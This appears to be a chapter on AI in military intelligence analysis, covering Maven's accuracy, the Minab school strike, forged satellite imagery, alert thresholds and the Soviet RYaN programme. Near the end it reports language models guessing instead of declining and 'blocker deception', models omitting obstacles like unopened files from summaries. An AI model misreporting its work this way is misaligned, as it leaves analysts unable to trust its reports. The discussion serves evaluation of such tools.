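A marked area means only that something is different. Ploughing, melting snow and a new camera angle all produce marks that have nothing to do with Northland's plans. The comparison also shows only what changed between its two dates, so a team that uses last week's image as its baseline won't notice a depot that Northland built last month.

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose there are 500 armoured vehicles in the strip and the detector raises 600 flags, 400 of them correct. Its recall is 400 out of 500, or 80%, and its precision is 400 out of 600, or about 67%.

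Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. At a stricter setting, the detector might draw 300 boxes, 285 of them correct. Precision rises to 95%, but recall falls to 57%. An analyst searching for a hidden brigade would probably accept the false alarms of the first setting. Someone choosing what to bomb should not, and even the stricter setting would leave 15 wrong boxes on the list. Precision also falls when real vehicles are scarce, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the boxes.

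An overall count can hide important errors. At the first setting, the detector reports 600 vehicles when there are 500. That total seems fairly close, even though a third of the boxes are wrong and a fifth of the vehicles are missing. The missing vehicles will tend to be the ones Northland has tried hardest to conceal.

### Maven and its accuracy

The best-known military detector came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its analysts had far more drone video and satellite imagery than they could look at. The name Maven now covers two things. NGA Maven is a set of image-analysis models run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets imagery for the US government. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines detections with other intelligence and helps staff choose and plan strikes. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director,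 said that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users and produced millions of detections a day (Whitworth 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*).

The most specific published accuracy figures are old. In early 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad conditions such as snow. These figures describe earlier models and are a poor guide to current ones. A commander also couldn't learn from them how often Maven mistook something else for a tank.

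The agency has since made a much stronger claim. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists, among the objectives Maven has helped commands with, improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". That could be true, given how much image recognition has improved. But the agency gives no test results, and the wording is unclear about whether the models have reached that level for every task or are still below it. A useful comparison would give recall and precision for people and software on the same images, with separate results for snow, camouflage and decoys.

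Newer official figures mostly measure speed. In what he called a "report card", Whitworth reported that the models' processing delay had improved by 80% in a year. That figure doesn't measure how well the system tells combatants from civilians, as it is meant to do. He also said that army leaders want units to make a thousand targeting decisions in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. By May 2025 his agency had accredited two models under a new pilot scheme, but he gave no scores for either.

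Evidence from the field is limited and not encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which rose after Maven was introduced. These findings are weak evidence of how well the models recognise objects, because casualties also depend on how many strikes commanders order and what they target.

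NGA also distributes some products that no analyst has touched. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the agency puts them in a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The template includes a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. Software fills in the details. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so that they could ask more questions.

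The label is a good idea because it tells the border team's leader that nobody has checked the boxes, which is easy to forget when they appear on a polished briefing screen. The leader would still need to know how often such boxes are wrong in this terrain, when the satellite took the image, and how old any other information on the screen is.

### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security in March, describes three missiles. After the first, the head teacher moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second hit that room. Airwars (2026) counts at least two missiles and at least 95 people wounded, in addition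 to those killed.

Reports of the death toll differ. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Airwars also lists at least 157. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that 123 of the 157 were children, and also gives the local prosecutor's count of 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. Early accounts in Just Security and NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) put the toll higher, at about 165. At that stage AFP could not verify any figure because its reporters had no access to the site (*What we know about alleged strike on Iran school*, 2026).

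In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission had written to the US government three times without a reply. The government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which ran the American campaign, conceded in May only that the incident "correlated" with an American strike.

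Satellite images taken after the attack helped establish what had happened. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 m, and Human Rights Watch's *Annotated satellite image* (2026) marks at least eight impact sites in a picture from 4 March. The pattern suggested a precision attack on the naval base next door, with the school among the buildings hit. The images couldn't show who had fired or why the school had been on a list of targets. President Trump blamed Iran, but investigators needed video and missile fragments to identify the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in that war.

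#### How the evidence went stale

According to Just Security, the school building had once been part of the naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built between it and the base, the watchtowers were removed, and three public entrances were opened. The new occupants painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school also had a website, and by 2026 even a search of Iranian business listings would have found it.

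Commercial images from 2018 showed the bright walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language summary of American reports, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that this tool was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as part of a military site, and Centcom officers used that label to prepare the strike.

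The *New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old. Using imagery that old is bad practice, but it can't be the whole explanation. An image from about 2019 would have been taken three years after the separation and one year after the pictures that showed the football pitch. Someone looking at it afresh had a good chance of seeing a school. It seems that people kept accepting a label that was older than the picture.

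The same dates limit what change detection could have done. Comparing images from 2012 and 2026 would probably have revealed the fence, the missing watchtowers and the new entrances, but starting from 2019 could not have revealed anything important because the building was already a school by then. Software would have needed to compare the current image with the database's description of the building, or with the school's website, to find the contradiction.

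The database problem predates these AI tools. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised long-standing deficiencies. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map.

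The lone analyst's missing note was only part of what went wrong before the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said senior officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence before using it. The Pentagon had also given up a programme that might have helped. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the programme called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025.

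#### What AI contributed

In March the prevailing account was that people had made the mistake. Officials thought an AI error unlikely, and Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would probably not have made this mistake. His sources said the base was a fixed target, probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades, while AI tools mostly help with unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would have checked the list again a day or two before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

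*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September report on an unreleased internal Pentagon review. Investigators blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. According to the Chinese summary, some Centcom staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent information in the intelligence behind a target. A spokesperson for Palantir, the system's supplier, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

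According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which could be true even if Maven recommended the site. "Recommended" is ambiguous, since the software might have moved an existing entry up a list or assembled a new case for striking it. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude inside it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon still had not released its findings as of late November.

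The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that people created the wrong label and failed to correct it, and that a system meant to bring the intelligence together did not expose the mistake. Just Security suggested in March that the software might have "laundered" the old classification by giving it an air of analytical confidence. The September findings make that more plausible, but they don't establish what appeared on the officers' screens or how much it influenced them.

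The pace of the strikes may also have mattered. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review what the systems gave them. But Minab was a fixed site, and the military had years to recheck it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. US doctrine provides for an optional, separate check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Centcom carried it out.

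#### What Centcom changed

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises a September Bloomberg report, describes the main ones. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Centcom has added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

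These changes address the right problem, and an automatic comparison with public maps might well have caught the error at Minab. But Maven can't correct the authoritative databases, so if it flags a school and nobody updates the entry, the next user who goes straight to the database will find the old label. The new checks will also miss some cases, and nobody has published what share. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

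A border team can guard against relying on outdated labels by writing beside each site on its map the date of the latest satellite image and the date a person last judged what the site was for. If a fuel depot in Northland has an image from this morning but a label from 2015, the team needs to check the site's purpose again before including it in the assessment.

### Fabricated images

An image can also mislead because somebody has altered it, invented it or given it a false caption. This happened before generative AI. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images to support its account, and outside analysts found wrong dates and signs of editing. For *Deep fake geography?* (2021), Bo Zhao and colleagues used a neural network to generate convincing satellite views of a Tacoma neighbourhood with the buildings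 and vegetation of other cities. Today's image generators let almost anyone attempt something similar.

A false caption is often enough to make a real satellite image misleading. After the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, social media accounts circulated a satellite picture as proof that Pakistan had damaged a fighter aircraft at India's Adampur air base. Damien Symon, an independent imagery analyst, dated the picture to before the fighting and concluded that it showed routine maintenance. Because the picture was real, a test for AI generation would not have flagged it.

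In the first days of the 2026 war, the Iranian newspaper *Tehran Times* posted before-and-after pictures that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Fact-checkers traced the "after" picture to an older image of an American base in Bahrain, which someone had altered with AI. Cars stood in exactly the same places in both images, which would be unlikely if one had been taken after a missile strike nearby.

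Checking an image's provenance means finding out where it came from and what has happened to it since. The best first step is to ask the satellite company for the original. Its archive records which satellite took the picture, when, and from what angle, and public orbital data can show whether that satellite was overhead. If nobody can name the satellite, the team should be suspicious.

Next, analysts check details a forger may have overlooked. Roads, rooflines and trees should match earlier images. Shadows should match the claimed time, because a shadow's length is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's elevation. A 10 m tower casts a 10 m shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a 17 m shadow at 30 degrees. An image from another satellite on the same day is even stronger evidence. Europe's free Sentinel-2 images, at 10 m per pixel, are too coarse to show a tank but can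 often show whether a large building has burned down.

Technical marks can sometimes help show whether an image has been generated or altered. Some AI companies put invisible watermarks in the pictures their models produce. A watermark is strong evidence of AI generation or editing, but many tools don't add one, so its absence proves little. A satellite company can also attach a cryptographic signature, which lets a recipient check that nobody has altered the file since the company signed it. The signature doesn't cover a caption somebody adds later, and an unaltered picture of a wooden decoy rocket launcher would also have a valid signature.

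Forgery is more of a worry with images from social media than with those the border team receives directly from its own government's satellites. A picture might appear online that seems to show Northland's tanks already across the border, and the leader's office could ask about it within minutes. Getting the original or a second image could take hours. Until then, the team can report that the picture exists, that it hasn't confirmed the source, and when the next satellite will pass over that stretch of the border.

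## Sorting reports and raising alerts

On its first night, the border team might receive several thousand satellite scenes, intercepts, news stories and social media posts, but have time to review only a few hundred. Sorting this material by urgency is called triage. Watch officers have always done it, and software now does a growing share of it.

Triage determines which evidence a person looks at, and assessment is the separate job of judging what that evidence means. If the team wrongly concludes that Northland is bluffing, a colleague can read the written conclusion and challenge it, but if a filter wrongly discards the report about blood supplies, nobody on the team knows there was anything to dispute. People can make the same mistake, as Siman-Tov's superior did in 1973 when he held back the lieutenant's papers, but software repeats it on every similar item.

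### From incoming reports to an alert

The software first filters out reports that fail a fixed test, such as those from outside the region or more than a week old. Filtering takes little computing but is risky, because a dropped report never gets a score. For example, a filter that keeps only reports naming places near the border would drop one about a blood drive in Northland's capital.

Next, the software groups duplicates, including reworded copies, and records where each came from, so that the team doesn't count the blood report twice. But if it merges two independent reports that use similar words, the team loses corroboration.

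Linking connects items about the same unit, place or person, such as a brigade's name in an intercept and a vehicle number in a photograph. American intelligence missed links like this in the 1980s, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret review that the US government released in 2015. Double agents had revealed that Soviet-bloc spies were changing what they looked for, but nobody connected this to the national list of warning indicators. The FBI had also noticed Czechoslovak spies hunting for signs of American war preparations, but that observation never reached the analysts.

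The software then scores each item for how likely it is to matter. The score can come from written rules, from a language model that reads the text, or from a model trained on items that analysts found useful in the past. A model trained this way will probably have the same blind spots as the analysts. The scored items are then ranked. An item ranked 40th can wait until morning, but an alert interrupts somebody immediately, even if that means waking the watch officer's boss.

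### Ten scenes in 10,000

Suppose 10,000 satellite scenes arrive each day and ten of them matter. A tool with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag nine of those ten, along with about 100 of the 9,990 scenes that don't matter. Only 9 of its roughly 109 flags, or about 8%, would be right, even though it would classify about 99% of all scenes correctly.

A list of flagged scenes that is 92% wrong is still much better than no list. Analysts who opened 50 of the 10,000 scenes at random each day would find one that mattered about every 20 days, compared with about four a day if they opened 50 of the 109 flagged scenes at random. They would still leave about five correctly flagged scenes unopened each day, in addition to the one that the tool missed.

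| Tool | Real flags | False flags | Real scenes found in 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9 | 100 | 4.1 |
| Recall raised to 100% | 10 | 100 | 4.5 |
| False-alarm rate halved | 9 | 50 | 7.6 |
| As described, but ranked so that 8 real flags are in the top 50 | 9 | 100 | 8 |

Perfect recall adds less than half a scene a day to what the team finds, because the analysts run out of time before they have opened every flag. Better ranking nearly doubles what they find without changing which scenes the tool flags. If the team had enough people to open every flag, the order would affect only how soon they found the nine, and they would need better recall to find more.

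So the best tool for one team may be the wrong one for another. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a study for the RAND Corporation that used a mathematical model of the errors such systems make. The benefit depends on the system's properties, how people use it and especially how much a command spends on the rest of the mission. They advise choosing the measure of success before building the tool.

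### When to raise an alert

Let *p* be the probability that an item matters, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging the item is a mistake only if it doesn't matter, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Ignoring it is a mistake only if it does matter, so the expected cost of ignoring it is *p* × *M*. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

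which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the team should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of mattering. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. This rule requires a calibrated probability, which many tools don't provide. It also works only if the team has time to look at what it flags. When the queue is full, opening one item means leaving another unopened, so a false alarm does more harm and the threshold should be higher.

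Each action needs its own threshold. Asking an analyst to open an image takes a minute or two, so a very low threshold makes sense. The threshold should be higher for waking the leader, and much higher for advising Southland to call up its reserves, because the consequences are more serious.

Decision-makers may disagree about how bad each mistake would be. Suppose two ministers accept the team's 40% chance of attack. One thinks that leaving Southland unprepared would be four times as bad as a needless call-up, so her threshold is 20% and she wants to act. The other fears that a call-up could provoke the war it is meant to prevent. He rates the two mistakes as equally bad, so his threshold is 50% and he wants to wait. The rule can't determine who is right, and more work on the estimate won't settle the matter unless it moves the estimate below 20% or above 50%. Anyone who sets an alert threshold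 is therefore judging how bad each mistake would be. The accountable commander should make that judgement, rather than accept the supplier's default setting.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false alarms start to ignore alarms, including the true ones. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is well known in hospitals, where bedside monitors beep all day. Skipping flags can be reasonable rather than simply lazy, since an analyst who skips one is usually right to do so when 92% of them are wrong.

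The alert rule can partly account for people ignoring alerts. If people act on only a share *r* of alerts, an alert prevents only that share of the harm from a miss, and the probability threshold for raising one becomes *F* / (*F* + *r* × *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2% when people respond to half the alerts. Each false alarm also makes people slightly less likely to respond to the next alert, and *F* should include that effect, though it is hard to measure.

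Analysts can therefore find more with a less sensitive tool. A stricter version of the scene detector might flag only seven of the ten real scenes but raise just 20 false alarms. Analysts would open all 27 flags and find seven real scenes. With the original tool, they get tired, open half of the 109 flags, and find four or five.

Leaders suffer from alarm fatigue too. In the spring of 1973 Israel raised its alert level because of Egyptian moves near the Suez Canal, and no attack came. The head of military intelligence had said war was unlikely, and being right probably made his reassurances more persuasive before the October attack. Warren and colleagues found a related weariness with new software among US Air Force intelligence staff. They recommend adopting fewer tools and choosing ones that fit the way people already work.

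### RYaN and the signs of a nuclear attack

In the 1980s the Soviet Union ran a warning programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", with a very long list of indicators and, as far as anyone can tell, no measure of its false alarms. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, launched it in May 1981. He and his colleagues feared that the United States was seeking the ability to destroy Soviet nuclear forces in a surprise first strike. New American missiles were due in West Germany in late 1983, and the Soviets calculated that these would cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes, though they overestimated the missiles' range.

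Much of the evidence comes from East German files. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, published and analysed a set of them. In February 1983 the KGB sent its London station 20 tasks, including estimating how much blood was in the blood banks. The KGB's 1984 catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack*, lists signs for officers to look for, including a crowded White House car park, former presidents arriving in Washington, and officials all leaving a dinner or a ball at once. It also lists troops who stay in their training areas "under the pretext to conduct exercises". By 1986 there were 292 indicators, and East German intelligence reported that it could cover 226 of them, at least partly.

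Many of these signs are sensible individually, but a long list produces alarms by chance. If each of 292 indicators had a 1% chance of appearing in a given month for some innocent reason, about three would appear in an average month. If they were independent, at least one would appear in 95% of months. They weren't independent, because a large exercise could set off dozens together. The KGB's report for November 1987 describes activities that touched on "basically all aspects" of the indicators, then predicts a quieter December because NATO's annual exercises were ending. Its report for October 1986 includes tighter policing against terrorism in France, West Germany and several other countries.

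Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who contributed to the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, found no sign in the files that anyone had ranked or weighted the indicators. The files also contain no threshold for how many indicators would have to appear before the KGB predicted an attack, and only passing references to the danger of false conclusions.

#### The computer model

RYaN also had a computer model that compared the overall strength of the two sides, on the theory that the United States might attack if it got far enough ahead. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that the model contained 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic power, and that about 200 KGB employees fed it data. The model set American power at 100, and its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and critically weak below 40. By 1984 the Soviet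 score had fallen to 45.

The score was precise, but nobody could test whether 40 was the right threshold, because there were no superpower first strikes to check it against. The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but it found no evidence that those leaders had tied military plans to the score.

It isn't clear how well the model worked. The board says it ran from 1979 and sent monthly reports to the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership. Miles uses archives from across the former Soviet bloc in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) to argue that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. East German officials doubted that the Soviet computing plans would work, and in 1986 intelligence officers still thought the technology needed significant improvement.

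#### What the reporters had to gain

From 1983, KGB stations had to report on RYaN every two weeks even if they had nothing new. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but had to pass on alarming information. Headquarters read the reports, became more worried and asked for more. Gordievsky called this a "vicious circle". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes two officers in London who complained that Moscow was mistaken. They thought their own station might be partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow.

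An officer who sends worrying news whether or not he is worried produces reports with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The people in Moscow couldn't tell this from the reports, and if twenty stations did the same, their reports would seem to corroborate each other. Some reports were reassuring, though. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, said the programme came down to regular statements that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Officers who wrote that every fortnight may have had trouble noticing if it stopped being true.

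#### Able Archer 83

Between 7 and 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a headquarters exercise called Able Archer. It did this every year, but the 1983 version used a new message format and simulated a move from normal readiness through every alert phase. It also ended a larger series of exercises in which 16,000 American troops flew to Europe under radio silence. Soviet planners had reason to suspect that an exercise could be cover for an attack, since they had used one that way before sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

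Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram that reported an alert at American bases and implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that Soviet forces had reacted in ways previously seen only in real crises. Air units suspended almost all flights from 4 to 10 November, apparently to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The board concluded that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack, but found it hard to judge how concerned they were.

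Historians still disagree about how dangerous this was. Miles argues that Soviet leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike and that the link between RYaN and Able Archer depends on Gordievsky's word. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN were still to come, and the KGB did not settle the full list of indicators until 1986. Russian memoirs of the period don't mention Able Archer. The timing of the alert is also disputed, and the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* notes that Miles places it in East Germany and Poland before the exercise began. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, also used East German records and thinks RYaN probably did not play a central part in the crisis.

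The National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* draws on Soviet documents. On 19 November 1983, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for attack. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit and others went on combat alert during Able Archer. But the archive concedes there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

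These documents are fairly good evidence that some senior Soviet officials were afraid. The evidence that RYaN caused their fear is much weaker, and it falls well short of showing that a computer nearly started a nuclear war. The incentive problem is better documented, because it doesn't depend on what happened in that one week.

American analysts also made a triage mistake in 1984, when they treated Soviet alarm as propaganda and wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought this much too confident. It wanted analysts to give each plausible explanation two weights, one for how probable it was and one for the risk of wrongly rejecting it. This is essentially the alert rule. Even if genuine Soviet fear had been the least likely explanation, it would still have deserved attention, because ignoring it could lead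 NATO to hold more frightening exercises.

### Current warning projects

Today's projects mostly look for changes in activity across large areas. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Two Strategic Commands Help Field SINBAD to Assess Commercial Monitoring* (2026) describes SINBAD (Smart Indicators and Warning Broad Area Detection), a pilot that tests whether commercial satellite services can meet the alliance's needs. The pilot uses daily images from the American company Planet to watch garrisons and other sites along NATO's eastern flank, including on Russian and Ukrainian territory. Via Satellite's *Planet Wins New NATO Intelligence Deal* (2025) reports Planet's claim that the service moves from watching known targets to detecting anomalies over broad areas.

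That could help the border team. Even a coarse daily image can show that a garrison 300 km from the border has emptied, which the team would miss if it watched only the 40 km strip. But unusual activity is often harmless. To judge the pilot, NATO needs the same numbers as in the 10,000-scene example, above all how many alerts analysts can check each day and how many of those matter.

NGA, the US imagery agency, has a similar project, ASPEN, meant to warn of changes in behaviour worldwide. In Defense Daily's *NGA Director Outlines AI Effort For Warning Indicators*, Whitworth called warning a larger mission than targeting because it is global. The agency already uses AI to flag unusual activity and wants some information to reach analysts in minutes instead of hours. But its deputy director, Brett Markham, said in May 2026 that some people believe it can watch everything all the time, adding,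 "I wish that were true." SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that the software is still worse than human analysts at interpreting context.

Missile warning leaves far less time for checking. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is looking for AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. A border team that gets a doubtful alert can wait for the next satellite pass, but an officer who may have an incoming missile on the screen has only minutes, so the designers have to do most of the work on false alarms beforehand.

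### Checking the rejected items

Having people check a random sample of what the tool rejects is worthwhile, but they will rarely find a missed item when important items are scarce. The tool in the example rejects 9,891 scenes a day, and one of them matters. Analysts who open 100 rejected scenes a day will find a missed one about once every 99 days.

If a month's 3,000 random checks find no missed scenes, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 3,000 (by a standard rule of thumb, at 95% confidence). That would be about ten missed scenes a day, as many as the tool is supposed to find in total.

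Analysts can learn more by checking where mistakes are likely. They can open the items that scored just below the threshold and those from the places they care about most, and also check a smaller random sample to catch errors nobody expected. When they learn of an important event from another source, they should search the rejected items for signs of it and find out why the tool rejected them.

Another method is to plant items whose importance is known. Airports do this by projecting pictures of guns into X-ray images of luggage. The border team's agency could insert old images of real build-ups into the daily stream and count how many the tool flags. If it catches 45 out of 50, its recall on such images is probably between 78% and 97%. A month of random sampling would reveal far less. But the result applies only to build-ups like the planted ones, so the agency should repeat the test as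 Northland's methods change. Ish and colleagues also recommend regularly re-evaluating and retuning these systems.

Opening raw material can also help analysts keep their skills. Warren and colleagues worry that analysts will lose these skills as AI takes over parts of the job, and suggest building datasets that train them to recognise useful information themselves. The rejected items would be good material for this training.

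### Flooding and starving a filter

An adversary who knows how the filter works can flood it. Suppose Northland sends empty trucks up and down its border roads and puts out decoys, adding 500 false flags a day to the 109. Analysts who open 50 of the 609 in random order now find fewer than one real scene a day, down from four. If they raise the threshold to reduce the number of flags, they may miss all the real scenes. Grouping alerts by place and cause helps, because 200 trucks on one road then count as a single item. The team should also treat the flood as evidence and ask why Northland would go to that expense during an ordinary exercise.

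Northland can starve the filter by giving it nothing to flag. If an alert needs 50 new vehicles in a day, Northland can move 40 a night and have 400 in place after ten nights without setting it off. It can also keep its radios silent and send orders by courier. The team can counter the slow build-up by adding a second alert for the total change over a month. It can also randomly choose some satellite targets and some of the rejected scenes it checks, because Northland can't plan around choices it can't predict.

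## AI help with hypotheses, drafts and forecasts

After sorting, the border team has a few hundred reports, three hypotheses and less than 36 hours to write an assessment. A language model can summarise the reports, propose and challenge explanations, draft the assessment and estimate the chance of an attack. Each task can produce different kinds of errors, so analysts need different checks for each.

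### Summarising many reports

Tools that summarise a closed collection of documents usually search for passages related to the question, then use a language model to write an answer from them, with references. An analyst can ask "What do we know about Northland's medical units?" without guessing which words the reports use.

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, ran one of the few controlled experiments on this kind of help. They tested deepCOM, a German tool that answers questions from a set of documents, shortens each document, and labels the people, places, organisations and dates. The participants were soldiers studying for a master's degree in intelligence, so most had little experience as analysts. Each had 30 minutes and the same 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria. About a third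 of the articles were useful, and the rest were distractions. Fourteen participants, chosen at random, had the AI functions, and the other 15 had the same screen with an ordinary keyword search.

The researchers scored the answers against those of seven experienced military analysts, who had no time limit and took nearly four hours on average. The AI group averaged 18.2 points and the control group 11.5. The AI group's probability ratings were about 18% closer to the analysts' than the control group's were, though this difference was only just statistically significant. The AI group was no more confident in its judgements than the control group.

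Most of the improvement came on questions with short factual answers. On questions that called for an argument, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A border team could therefore expect AI to help it find out which medical units have moved, but this experiment gives little reason to expect help in working out why they moved.

The test also included two trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the right answer was "none". DeepCOM's search got both wrong because it always found a passage that looked like an answer. If the border team asked which brigade has orders to cross the border, a tool like this might name one from an old exercise report even if no brigade had such orders.

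#### Guesses and omissions

Newer models can still guess when they should admit that they don't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, looks at the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, guessed on 59% of such questions (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). It had earlier reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

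These rates don't show which model makes the fewest mistakes overall. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 20 would give about 12 wrong answers. One that answers only 40 correctly and guesses on 11% of the other 60 would give about seven, but it would leave far more questions unanswered. The test also covers general factual knowledge, so the border team would need to measure how often a model guesses when given the team's own reports.

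A model that leaves out information can do as much harm as one that guesses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor. The company found that extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the behaviour "blocker deception". In the border example, a model might be unable to open 12 of 300 reports, perhaps including the blood report, and still summarise the night's intelligence without mentioning the gap. The reader would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

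#### Checking a summary

The most important check is to read the cited passage behind every statement that matters to the conclusion. This catches invented facts and lost caveats. For example, shortening a draft can easily turn "one source reports that blood supplies are moving" into "blood supplies are moving", which removes the doubt that cut the likelihood ratio from 6 to about 2.

Letting a model rephrase the reports adds to the risk. When Nitzl and colleagues tried this, the summaries included facts from the model's training data. They had more success with summaries made mostly by deleting parts of the original sentences.

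Checking citations does not reveal what a summary has left out. Ordinary software should therefore record which files the tool opened, so that nobody has to rely on the model's account of its work. Analysts can also read a few reports in full and check whether the summary omits anything important. Before relying on a tool, they should ask it several questions that they know the reports can't answer.

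### Proposing and attacking hypotheses

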